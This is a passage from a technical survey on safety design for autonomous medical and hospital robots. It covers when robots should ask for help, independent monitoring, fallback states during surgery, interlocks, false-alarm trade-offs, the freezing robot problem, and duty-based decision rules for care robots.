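The guarantee here is that the robot completes the task at least, say, 95% of the time, provided that the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. This holds because the options kept include the correct one in at least 95% of cases, and the person, if asked, will pick it. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the step at which the model was least confident in the correct option. They used 400 calibration cases, which let them state the guarantee with 99% confidence for that particular set. KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

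Later work has mostly dealt with what KnowNo left out. A robot may understand an instruction perfectly but be unable to carry it out, so *LBAP* (2024) added a check that each option is feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) found that poorly designed scores make the robot keep too many options and ask too often. It also considers cases where all the robot's proposed actions are wrong in the same way. Asking a person to choose among them is then pointless, so the robot needs to recognise that it cannot do the task.

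*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) applied this idea to surgery. It used 120 pairs of instructions and images to calibrate a system that classifies a surgeon's request as clear or ambiguous and asks the surgeon when it is uncertain. Acting on a request to "hold that back" could be dangerous if the robot picked the wrong tissue, and asking takes only a few seconds.

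It is less clear how well conformal prediction suits a policy that makes many small movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) found it useful mainly as a baseline, and less reliable than a network trained on examples in which people had marked where the robot needed help.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate when a robot asks for help based on whether the whole task fails. Their monitor predicts how far the robot's next movement differs from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help if the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. A request changes what happens afterwards, so the team cannot work out the effect of a threshold from old recordings. They run the complete robot on every calibration task with each candidate threshold and count the failures. They then use a statistical test to reject any threshold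 that has not shown a low enough failure rate, and choose the remaining threshold that produces the fewest requests.

In simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot without help. The approach is more relevant to surgery than a limit on false alarms, but it needs many runs. With ten candidate thresholds, a 5% limit on failures and 95% confidence, even a threshold with no failures would need 104 runs to pass, or 1,040 runs for all ten. That many runs would be easy in a simulator but could not be done in patients. In their survey of long manipulation tasks, Kim and colleagues described help requests triggered by uncertainty as immature, and these results do not yet change that assessment for surgery.

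### Can a mistaken robot recognise its mistake?

The main objection to self-assessment is that a model that is wrong about the world may also be wrong about its own reliability. Suppose the cutter's network mistakes an artery for a strip of fat and is 99% confident. Every method described here could miss this error. Four other networks trained on the same images would probably make the same mistake, and the image as a whole looks normal. The cut goes as predicted until the blade reaches the artery, and no surgeon has had to take over in a similar place.

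The experiments partly support the objection. When Huang and colleagues added blood to the camera's view, disagreement among the three policies revealed only 3 of the 40 resulting failures, because the policies all received the same obscured image and agreed about what to do. The world model's own uncertainty revealed only 4.1% of all failures, but a monitor that compared the same model's predictions with what happened revealed 95.6%. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a robot's confidence in itself than to a monitor that checks the robot's expectations against new observations.

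The usual reply is to add an independent monitor with different sensors. The cutter could carry a small ultrasound probe that detects flowing blood, which might reveal an artery that looks like fat on camera. Suppose the camera network misses the artery in 1 operation in 1,000, and the probe misses 1 artery in 20. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 1 operation in 20,000.

Shared causes can remove most of this benefit. If a fifth of the camera network's errors have a cause that also makes the probe fail, both miss the artery in about 1 operation in 4,200. Even a probe that worked perfectly the rest of the time would lower the rate only to 1 in 5,000. Designers would gain more by finding the shared cause than by buying a better probe.

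Such causes are easy to overlook. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, warns that duplicate components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. Empleo and colleagues include a separate safety layer, tested only on recorded movements, that is designed to keep the needle inside a permitted region even if the uncertainty monitor fails. This layer does not depend on the policy's confidence, but it does need to know where the needle is. The sensors in a da Vinci arm are at the motor end of cables that can go slack, so the measured position may be wrong, and the layer may then allow a movement that takes the needle outside the region.

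A second sensor of the same kind may also add little. When Huang and colleagues raised an alarm if either of their two cameras detected a problem, detection rose only from 95.6% to 96.2%. A different kind of monitor helped much more. Adding a check for unfamiliar images to the weaker, fixed camera raised its detection rate from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

A manufacturer that claims its monitor is independent should therefore test that claim. It could expose the robot and the monitor to the same problems at the same time, such as smoke, a power dip or a wrongly calibrated arm, and report how often both failed. Separate error rates for each cannot show this.

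## What should a robot do when it cannot safely continue?

An alarm protects a patient only if the robot's response is safer than carrying on. Stopping is usually right for a delivery robot in an empty corridor, but it can be dangerous when a robot is operating on someone or helping them move. A surgical robot that stops with a clip half closed leaves the duct pinched and unsealed, and if it stops beside a bleeding vessel, the patient keeps losing blood. A care robot that stops while helping someone out of a chair leaves that person half standing, with their weight on the machine.

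Designers therefore have to plan a fallback, the action the robot takes when it cannot continue its task as intended. The fallback is meant to bring the robot to the minimum-risk state, which is not always a standstill.

Gao and colleagues describe three categories of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately, so its motors no longer control how it comes to rest. In category 1, it brakes under control and then loses power. In category 2, it brakes the same way but keeps its power. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, although the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard.

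Surgical robots are likely to need the exceptions more often than factory robots do, because a factory robot without power is usually harmless. A surgical arm holding an organ out of the way might sag when its motors lose power, and its gripper might open or stay clamped shut, depending on how it was built.

### How the minimum-risk state changes during an operation

Hawkins and colleagues advise that the strategy for minimising risk should depend on the state of both the system and its surroundings. One of their examples is a drone that severe weather has blown out to sea. Landing might be the safest option for a drone in trouble over a field, but not for one over water.

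In surgery, the operation itself changes the robot's surroundings. The table describes the removal of a kidney tumour, in which a surgeon clamps the kidney's blood supply and a robot does the cutting.

| Moment | Minimum-risk state | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The arms are moving above the kidney | Standstill | Nothing is touching the patient, and waiting costs little |
| The clamp is on, but nobody has cut | Instruments away, clamp released | Every minute of waiting harms the kidney |
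| The robot is making the first cut around the tumour | Current off, needle out of the tissue | A hot needle that stops moving goes on burning one spot |
| The robot is cutting under the tumour while a gripper lifts it | Current off, needle out, gripper still holding | A half-detached tumour could tear if the gripper pulled, or cover the cut if it let go |
| The tumour is out, but the kidney is still open | Clamp on, with a surgeon closing the wound | Releasing the clamp would cause bleeding, and leaving it on harms the kidney |
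| The surgeon has repaired the kidney and released the clamp | Instruments away, with someone watching for bleeding | The robot has nothing left to do |

An action that is safe at the end of an operation can be dangerous partway through. When Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot finishes, it retracts the needle, releases the gripper's vacuum and returns both arms to their starting positions. If it did this halfway through the deep cuts, it would drop the tumour back onto the wound. While the kidney is open, repositioning the arms is not enough to make the patient safe, because someone still has to sew the kidney closed.

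The robot must identify the current phase to choose the right fallback. In the rabbit study, the network's phase labels matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time, so a robot that relied on them would often choose the wrong fallback. The kidney robot avoids this problem by following a fixed sequence of 15 programmed states. Its software always tracks the current step, although the tissue may not be in the condition that the step was programmed for.

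### From retrying to abandoning the task

The table lists eight fallbacks, starting with those that leave the robot the most autonomy.

| Fallback | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The failed attempt did no damage and its cause may have passed | The action is irreversible, or the same cause will defeat the next attempt |
| Slow down | The robot's information is sound but arrives late | Harm grows with time, as when an artery is clamped |
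| Use a simpler controller | The fault is in the main controller, and the simpler one can still reach a safe state | Both controllers rely on the sensor that failed |
| Hold still | The instrument is supporting something or pressing on a bleeding point, and help is near | A hot blade is touching tissue, or nobody is coming |
| Withdraw | The way out is known and clear | The instrument is holding a vessel shut |
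| Ask a question | The patient is stable, and a person knows something the robot does not | The patient would come to harm before the answer arrived |
| Hand over | A competent person is ready and can see what is happening | The person needs longer to take control than the patient can wait |
| Abandon the task | The unfinished task is harmless, or someone else can finish it | The robot has begun something that nobody else is in a position to finish |

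A robot should not try each fallback on this list in turn until one succeeds. If an artery is bleeding, the robot's retries leave the surgeon less time to stop the bleeding. The robot can also combine fallbacks, for instance by holding still while it asks a question.

Retries need a limit because the causes of failure often persist. If each attempt to grip tissue had an independent 30% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail only 2.7% of the time, but the chance is higher when the same problem affects every attempt. The kidney robot's gripper kept losing its hold on one patient's phantoms because the top of the tumour was too small for the suction pad to seal properly. If the robot had repeated its own movement, it might have failed again for the same reason.

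Switching to a simpler controller is attractive when the main one is a learned policy that nobody can fully verify. In this design, called a simplex architecture, the advanced controller normally runs the robot and a verified backup takes over when needed. Gao and colleagues explain that the switch has to happen early enough for the backup to recover despite delays in sensing and switching. Designers also need a rule for returning control that prevents the robot from switching back and forth. Researchers have verified such a switch for a model of an inverted pendulum, a pole that a machine keeps balanced. Tissue is much harder to model, so a surgical backup might do very little, such as switching off the current and moving the needle back along the last centimetre of its path, and even that is safe only if no tissue has moved into the path.

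A more cautious method, called a predictive safety filter, allows a movement only if the robot could still reach a safe state afterwards using a backup plan. Surgical robots cannot always meet this condition because some steps, such as cutting a duct, cannot be undone. Before an irreversible step, the robot should instead confirm that it has everything it needs to complete that step, such as a clear view, a loaded clip and a surgeon nearby. Once it has cut halfway through, finishing may be the best fallback.

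A robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to resume its task. For example, after a surgeon stops a bleed, the immediate danger is over, but the anatomy has changed. The robot would need new images and a new plan, and the rest of the surgery might be outside its operating conditions.

### Choosing by expected harm

Designers can compare fallbacks by estimating how much harm each would cause in every situation the robot might be in. They multiply each harm by the probability of the situation and add up the results:

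expected harm of an action = Σ P(situation) × harm of the action in that situation

Suppose the imaginary clip robot has half closed a clip on the artery that supplies the gallbladder when smoke covers the lens. The clip may be in the right place, it may have caught the main bile duct, or the artery may have torn inside the jaws. The table scores harm from 0 to 100, where 100 is an injury that needs major repair. The numbers are illustrative, and the scores for holding and withdrawing assume that a surgeon can take over within a minute.

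| Situation | Probability | Hold still | Withdraw | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip correctly placed | 80% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bile duct caught | 15% | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Artery torn | 5% | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| **Expected harm** | | **3.35** | **5.7** | **15.5** |

Holding still has an expected harm of 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.35, the lowest of the three. It is the best action only if an artery is torn, but it is never disastrous. Continuing would be best 80% of the time, but the 15% chance of crushing the bile duct outweighs that benefit.

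The best action depends mostly on the chance that the clip has caught the bile duct. If the chance of a torn artery is 5%, continuing is best when the chance of a caught duct is below about 1.8%, holding still is best between about 1.8% and 41%, and withdrawing is best above that. If the robot could rule out a tear almost completely, withdrawing would be slightly better than holding still.

This shows which information is worth getting. If the robot could clear the lens and see for certain whether it had caught the duct, it would withdraw if it had and continue if it had not. The expected harm would fall to 0.8, so clearing the lens would be worthwhile if it added less than about 2.5 points of harm.

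The time until help arrives can also change which action is safest. If the harm from holding still grew in proportion to the wait, holding would become worse than continuing after a little more than four and a half minutes. Withdrawing would be no better by then, because a torn artery would bleed until help arrived. Hawkins and colleagues recognise a similar case, in which continuing autonomously is the safest option because a system has left its operating conditions but cannot hand over to anyone. For a surgical robot, this is mainly a reason to keep a surgeon close by.

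The calculation is less objective than it looks. A robot with a covered lens is poorly placed to estimate the probabilities, and the harm scores are value judgements. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. Designers should therefore work out the choices in advance with surgeons and patients, test how much each number can change before the best choice changes, and give the robot a simple rule for each phase.

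### Four interlocks on a kidney robot

Kilmer and colleagues protected their kidney robot with four interlocks, which are safeguards that prevent or stop a dangerous action:

1. An assistant can disable the arms' connection to outside software. The arms then reject further commands but continue to support their own weight, so the tools stay where they are. The assistant can also unplug the cutting needle, which ends the current immediately.
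2. The supervisor can shut down the program that sends movement commands. A watchdog, which is a timer that trips when commands stop arriving, then applies a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 milliseconds for the gripper arm.
3. The software limits the speed of the tools to 2 millimetres per second in tissue, 5 near tissue and 60 in free space.
4. The supervisor has to approve every cutting plan before the cutting arm moves. If the supervisor rejects a plan, the robot takes a new image and plans again.

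The watchdog works below the level of the planning software, so the supervisor can stop the arm without waiting for the planner to reach a convenient point. This is valuable if the planner has failed. But the arm can stop anywhere, including with its needle in the kidney. The robot's software could not control the needle's power supply, so after the supervisor stopped the arm, the needle would keep heating the same spot until the assistant unplugged it. A version for patients should have one control that stops the arm and switches off the current.

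The speed limit is meant to give the supervisor about 3 seconds to react, the time the needle takes to cross a 6-millimetre margin of healthy tissue. But the narrowest margin the robot left in each operation averaged only 2.2 millimetres, which the needle could cross in 1.1 seconds. It is doubtful that a person can notice a problem and react in that time.

In the eight main operations, the supervisor rejected 20 plans and nobody used an emergency control. Human safety interventions therefore came almost entirely through plan approval, which Kilmer and colleagues call the principal interlock against unintended cutting. However, approval happens before a cut, so it cannot help with problems that develop during one.

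None of the four interlocks makes the robot do anything useful for the patient, such as withdrawing the needle or pressing on a bleeding vessel. This did not matter in the experiments because the artificial kidneys could not bleed. Kilmer and colleagues list handling bleeding as future work. They also suggest monitoring the vacuum pressure to detect a lost grip, and using the network's own uncertainty to trigger a new plan automatically.

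### A stop that only a person can clear

Some robots can restart by themselves once a danger has passed, while others stay stopped until a person intervenes. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon. The researchers tested the robot, a Unitree G1, in simulated operations.

The robot has three layers of protection. While walking, it slows as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon and stops at the edge. During handovers, a vision-language model checks for unexpected closeness or movement. If the model detects a risk, the robot interrupts the handover and moves away, then continues once the model classifies the situation as safe.

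The third layer is an independent supervisor, a program that monitors the robot's joints for abnormal force, excessive speed and persistent shaking. If it detects any of these, it ends the current action and blocks further movement. This stop is latched, meaning that it stays in force after the cause has gone. At each moment, the rule is:

stopped now = fault now OR (stopped before AND no outside reset)

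After a fault, the robot stays stopped until the fault has cleared and someone has reset it. The supervisor also overrides the other two layers, so a planner cannot restart a stopped robot.

A latch prevents a robot from repeatedly stopping and starting when a reading hovers around its limit. Hawkins and colleagues warn about this and suggest treating a system as outside its operating conditions for a minimum period. However, a latch requires a person to restart the robot after every nuisance stop. Jia and colleagues' division seems sensible. If someone has walked too close, the cause is visible and will probably pass, so an automatic restart is reasonable. An unexpected force could mean that the robot has hit a patient or damaged a joint, so someone should find out which happened before the robot restarts.

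The supervisor was most useful in the cameras' blind zone, where the robot responded protectively in 100% of tests with the supervisor on and 40% with it off. There were only five of these trials, so by the formula used earlier for surgical trials, the true failure rate with the supervisor on could still be as high as 45%. The supervisor responded to force in about 20 milliseconds, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds. The two times are measured from different events, so they are not strictly comparable, but 4.8 seconds is too slow to protect a surgeon who suddenly reaches across the robot.

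Gao and colleagues note that a legged robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride. A stop for a humanoid therefore has to block its task movements while keeping its balance control on. The walking rule also causes a problem because it sets the robot's speed to zero at the edge of the protected area and everywhere inside it. A robot that had drifted inside could not walk out, although leaving would usually be safer than standing beside the surgeon.

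### Insulin pumps and other closed-loop devices

Automated insulin delivery shows how a device can keep treating a patient after losing its automation. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software adjusts the pump's insulin delivery every few minutes. If the sensor fails, the software can no longer calculate how much insulin to give. Continuing at the last rate could be dangerous, because the software may have raised it temporarily for a meal. Stopping is also dangerous, because pumps use fast-acting insulin and a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours of losing it.

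These systems therefore fall back on a rate that does not depend on the sensor. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G switches to a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes and then to manual mode, in which the pump follows a preset schedule and the user makes the adjustments. Insulet's Omnipod 5 uses the lower of the preset rate and a rate based on its recent automated delivery. The lower rate makes sense for a short gap, though less so for a whole day, because too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar before a slight shortage does much harm.

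Stopping is sometimes right. Many insulin pumps suspend delivery when a working sensor shows glucose falling towards a dangerous level. The safest delivery rate therefore depends on the last sensor reading, whether the sensor still works, and how long the problem has lasted.

Insulin systems are one type of physiologic closed-loop device, which measures something in the body and automatically adjusts treatment to control it. Others adjust a ventilator's oxygen or the drugs that support blood pressure. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a fallback mode as the mode or state that a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault", a definition taken from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing these controllers. The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard's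 development process or an equivalent one.

The FDA guidance asks manufacturers to study how patients respond to the treatment, including delays, differences between patients and disturbances such as meals or other drugs. Manufacturers should use this knowledge to design safe fallback modes and decide what to tell the user, but the guidance does not prescribe a particular fallback. The FDA stresses that a fallback that is safe for one group of patients, place or clinical routine may not be safe for another. A ventilator that reverts to fixed settings might be acceptable in intensive care, where a nurse can respond quickly, but not in the home of someone who lives alone. Manufacturers should also consider the effects of any single fault and of faults that interact. When an automated mode ends, the device should give the user information about its own state, the patient's state and the treatment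 delivered.

These recommendations do not directly cover a robot that cuts or clips tissue, because it does not use feedback to control a physiological variable such as blood pressure. Its makers could still borrow the approach, but they would need to define a fallback more broadly, because a robot that encounters an inflamed gallbladder may need a fallback even when it has no fault to detect.

### Testing the fallback

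A fallback needs its own tests, because normal operations rarely use it. Testing a kidney robot with ten possible faults in each of the six phases described above would mean testing 60 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% in every combination would take 59 successful runs of each, or 3,540 runs in total.

A second fault may also occur during the fallback. The robot might start to withdraw because smoke has covered the lens, then find that tissue has caught on the needle. If any of the other nine faults could follow the first, there are 540 combinations and nearly 32,000 runs, most of which would have to take place in a simulator. Gao and colleagues describe software that searches simulated disturbances for those that cause a failure, or for the most likely way to reach one. Such a search finds weaknesses faster than random testing, but only those that the simulator can reproduce.

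Designers also have to decide what happens when the fallback fails. If tissue resists as the robot withdraws the needle, the robot could stop pulling at a set force, hold still and call the surgeon. The last resort should work without software. On a surgical robot, it might be a mechanical release that lets staff open the jaws and lift the arm away by hand.

A single cause can disable both the main system and its backup. Gao and colleagues list processor time and memory among the resources the two may share. If both rely on the same wrong estimate of the robot's position, the main controller will cut in the wrong place, and the backup may withdraw along the wrong path. A team can test for shared failures by overloading the processor, or by giving both controllers the same false position while the robot is cutting a phantom.

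The kidney robot's interlocks are separated well enough that the assistant could still disable the arms and unplug the needle if the supervisor's computer froze. But both safeguards depend on people, and the same distraction could affect both. Tests should therefore include the staff and use faults they do not expect.

Returning to autonomous operation also needs testing. Hawkins and colleagues list the possible transitions between autonomous and manual control, inside and outside the operating conditions. A system should never begin to act autonomously while it is outside those conditions. For the kidney robot, testers could simulate a bleed, let a surgeon take over, and then check that the robot rejects a command to restart before the bleeding is controlled.

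The team should judge each test by the condition of the patient, or of the phantom used in place of one. A robot could stop in 2 milliseconds and still fail because it left a hot needle in the kidney. The most realistic test would end with a surgeon finishing the operation from the point where the robot stopped. The team could then measure the blood lost, the damage to the kidney and how long the kidney went without a blood supply. The phantom would need artificial blood flowing through it, which researchers already know how to make.

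Hospital staff can repeat some of these checks before every operation, such as confirming that the emergency control stops the arm and switches off the current, which takes a minute or two. They cannot rehearse a withdrawal from a half-cut kidney, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's tests for that.

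## How can a robot stay safe without getting stuck?

Every fallback interrupts the robot's work, so a robot that falls back too readily may never finish anything. Rules that only prohibit actions, such as hitting someone or handing over the wrong drug, don't prevent this, because even a delivery robot that never leaves its charging dock obeys them all.

### Rules that a motionless robot breaks

To rule out such a robot, designers also have to specify what it must achieve. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A progress property, which computer scientists usually call a liveness property, requires that the robot eventually completes or properly ends its task. A robot that carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward might have one of each:

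- **Safety:** the robot never moves faster than 0.3 metres per second within 1 metre of a person.
- **Progress:** within 30 minutes of loading, either an authorised nurse has the medicine, or the robot has told the pharmacy that the delivery failed and where the medicine is.

The time limit makes the progress property testable. If the robot only had to deliver the medicine "eventually", waiting at a lift for six hours would not break the rule, because the robot could still make the delivery later.

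The robot is allowed to report a failed delivery because it cannot make a nurse come to the door. But a robot could then satisfy both properties by staying in its dock and reporting every delivery as failed. The designers therefore also need to set a minimum success rate, such as 95% of daytime deliveries reaching a nurse within 30 minutes.

Progress is also harder to prove than safety. The safety proof for the skull-base robot held no matter how the surgeon pushed the tool, but a progress proof has to assume something about how people behave, because someone standing in a doorway can block the robot indefinitely. It might assume, for instance, that staff move a trolley within five minutes of being asked. The proof is of little use on a ward where they don't.

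*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats both safety and the ability to do the task as necessary, and warns that a completion rate counts safe and unsafe successes together. A hospital should therefore ask for four numbers: how many deliveries the robot completed safely, completed while breaking a safety rule, abandoned safely, and abandoned after breaking a rule.

### How quickly false alarms add up

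Suppose a robot's monitor makes one check a second, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. A 40-minute task has 2,400 checks, so the robot will make 2.4 nuisance stops on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^2400 ≈ 91%

To bring that chance down to 5%, the designers would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 47,000 per check.

Checks a second apart are rarely independent, because a reflection that confuses the laser scanner now will probably still be there a second later. If false alarms always came in bursts of ten, a task would still average 2.4 false alarms but only 0.24 bursts, so about 21% of tasks would be interrupted. The false-alarm rate per check is therefore a poor guide to how often staff will have to rescue the robot.

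The simplest way to reduce nuisance stops is to raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more dangers. How many more depends on how well its score separates safe situations from dangerous ones. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and have a mean of 0 in safe situations and 4 in dangerous ones. Raising the threshold from 3.09 to 4.09 then reduces the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 47,000.

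Another remedy is a persistence test, in which the robot stops only if the alarm repeats. The table compares these rules, assuming that the checks are independent and that a danger lasts at least three checks.

| The robot stops after | Tasks with a nuisance stop | Dangers caught at the first check | Dangers caught within three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, threshold 3.09 | 91% | 82% | 99% |
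| One alarm, threshold 4.09 | 5% | 46% | 85% |
| Two alarms in three checks, threshold 3.09 | 0.5% | 0% | 91% |
| Three alarms in a row, threshold 3.09 | Under 0.001% | 0% | 55% |

Waiting for two alarms in three checks looks like the best compromise for a delivery robot, which can wait an extra second if it is already moving slowly near people. It would be a bad rule for the imaginary tissue cutter, whose blade could reach the artery before the second alarm. A persistence test also ignores any danger that appears in only one check, and it does little to filter out bursts of false alarms, since ten in a row will pass it.

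A graded response avoids some of this trade-off by reducing the delay from false alarms. The delivery robot could halve its speed at the first alarm, which would cut its braking distance to a quarter, and stop only if the alarm continued. If each false alarm meant three seconds at half speed, 2.4 of them would delay the delivery by less than four seconds. If each one meant a full stop and a two-minute wait for someone to restart the robot, the delay would be nearly five minutes. However, a robot that slows down instead of stopping keeps moving towards a danger that may be real.

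### The freezing robot problem

A robot can get stuck even without a false alarm, when its planner classifies every route as unsafe. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem.

A conventional planner predicts where each person will walk and searches for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose a person half a metre wide is walking towards the robot down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, and the uncertainty in their sideways position grows by 25 centimetres in each direction every second. Four seconds ahead, the strip they could occupy is 2.5 metres wide, which fills the corridor. The planner finds no clear path, so the robot stops, even though the person would have stepped aside.

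Better predictions would help in this case, but they would not solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats Trautman and Krause's argument that a robot could know everyone's exact path and still freeze. Two nurses walking side by side down a corridor might leave 50 centimetres free on either side. A robot 60 centimetres wide cannot get past if its planner treats their paths as fixed. People regularly pass each other in such corridors by each moving over a little.

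Trautman and Krause's solution is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. Their model starts with a separate prediction for each of them. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room people usually keep, and *α*, a number just below 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 0 when the two would collide and close to 1 when they are far apart. This makes combinations with a collision very improbable, and those in which the nurses and the robot all give way more probable. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

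In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with 488 runs in a busy cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of their model. So a robot that treats people as unpredictable obstacles may be less safe as well as slower.

A robot can rely less on people to make way for it in a hospital than in a cafeteria. A patient with crutches or a drip stand may be unable to step aside, and someone with poor sight may not notice the robot. The robot should therefore move slowly towards the gap it expects and give way if the gap does not open. *Frozone* (2020) describes a more cautious method, in which the robot predicts where pedestrians are likely to hem it in and steers around that area. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost* points out that crowds can also hide the landmarks a robot uses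 to work out where it is, so a robot that keeps moving may get lost.

### Deadlock and endless retries

Two robots can also block each other. Suppose one robot is in a lift and waits for the doorway to clear before leaving, while another stands in the doorway and waits for the lift to empty. Each robot is following a sensible rule, but neither will ever move, a situation called deadlock. The usual solution is a priority rule, such as letting the robot in the lift leave first and making the other one wait two metres back.

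Robots can also get stuck while moving. If two meet in a corridor and both sidestep towards the same wall, then both towards the other, they can keep blocking each other indefinitely. If each chooses a side at random, they have a 50% chance of getting past each other on each attempt, and less than a 1% chance of still being stuck after seven attempts.

Each time a robot fails at a task, the cause is more likely to be lasting. Suppose that when a robot cannot board a lift, there is an 80% chance that the cause is temporary, such as a crowd, and a 20% chance that it is lasting, such as a lift that is out of service. If the cause is temporary, each retry has a 70% chance of working. The first retry therefore has a 56% chance of working overall. If it fails, the second has a 38% chance, and with further failures the chance falls to 19% for the third and 7% for the fourth. Two or three retries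 are reasonable here, after which the robot should take another route or ask for help.

The retry limit has to apply to the whole task. If the counter resets whenever the robot makes a new plan, the robot may try the east lift three times, try the west lift three times, and then go back to the east lift, repeating this cycle without ever exceeding its limit or reaching its destination.

### Delivery robots in a working hospital

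In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied how staff at one hospital responded to an autonomous delivery robot and found that reactions differed greatly between units. Staff in the postpartum units, which look after mothers and newborn babies, fitted the robot into their routine. In the medical units, heavy traffic and clutter in the robot's path caused breakdowns. Staff there had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It disrupted their work, and they resisted using it.

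The study is old, and newer robots have better sensors and can often call a lift or open a door over the hospital's network. But the study's main finding probably still holds, because it was as much about the wards as about the robot.

The study is an ethnography, so it is better evidence of why robots get stuck than of how often they do. Independent figures on how often hospital robots need help are hard to find. A manufacturer's count of completed deliveries is a poor substitute because it includes deliveries where a nurse had to free the robot.

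Small failure rates add up over a route. If a trip involves four doors and two lifts, and the robot gets through each of them 99% of the time, about 6% of trips will need help. A robot that makes 60 trips a day would then call for help three or four times. If each call took three minutes and each trip saved a ten-minute walk, the hospital as a whole would save ten hours of walking a day and spend about ten minutes helping the robot. But if porters used to do the walking and nurses now help the robot, the nurses only lose time. This may be partly why the medical units resented the robot.

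Remote assistance can take some of that burden off the ward. Aethon, a maker of hospital delivery robots, has staff who monitor its machines remotely. A remote operator can look at what is in the way, restart the robot or send it by another route, but someone nearby has to move a trolley or hold a fire door. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, office robots without arms, asked passers-by to press lift buttons for them. A hospital robot would have to be more careful about whom it asks, because a passer-by may be a patient who has just had surgery or a nurse on the way to an emergency.

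Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding help a robot needs can reduce safety or stop it from finishing its task. A low number of requests for help is therefore not a good target by itself. A more useful field study would record the cause of every stop, how long the robot waited, who freed it, and what that person had been doing.

### A care robot with a duty to act

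Care robots face a similar conflict between acting and holding back, and they also have to consider a person's wishes. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that looks after an older person and weighs the harm of doing too little against the harm of doing too much. It has six possible actions, none of which is standing still: charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medicine, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who refuses, notifying an overseer, and looking for a task.

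The robot scores each action against seven duties. It should keep its commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm, do good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect the patient's autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility. The immobility is apparently the patient's and not the robot's. Positive scores mean that an action satisfies a duty and negative scores that it violates it. These are the scores from one worked example, leaving out the three duties on which every action scored zero:

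| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chose to remind the patient. Reminding scores 2 points higher than charging on commitments but 2 points lower on readiness, so the robot cannot decide by adding up the points. It needs a principle that determines which differences matter more.

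The principle comes from a program called GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth*. Ethicists give the program pairs of actions and state which is better, and it looks for a rule that agrees with all their answers. A simplified example with two duties, minimising harm and respecting autonomy, shows how this works:

1. A patient refuses a drug that prevents serious harm. The ethicists prefer telling a nurse, which scores (1, −1), to keeping quiet, which scores (−1, 1). The difference in favour of the better action is (2, −2).
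2. The program starts with a rule that prefers every action to every other. It raises the minimum differences that the rule demands until the rule no longer prefers the worse action. Requiring a harm difference of at least −1 is enough.
3. Another patient postpones a drug when waiting does no harm. The ethicists prefer to accept this, and the difference is (0, 2). The rule now gives a wrong answer, because it would also prefer telling the nurse.
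4. The program raises the minimums again, and adds an alternative when a single set of minimums cannot fit both cases. The new rule prefers an action if it is better on harm by at least 1, or if it is no more than 1 worse on harm and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists answer them differently, the program prompts for another feature or a finer scale to distinguish them. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson report a principle for medication reminders that has nearly the same form as this simplified one but includes a third duty, to benefit the patient.

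Their paper also describes such a robot at work in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. By the second reminder, a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in pain without it. This time the resident ignores the robot, so it explains the problem to him, and when he doesn't answer, it tells a nurse. Later, its battery gets so low that charging takes priority over everything else. Because it has a duty to stay ready, the robot charges before it gets stranded, but its duty to do good keeps it from sitting on its charger all day.

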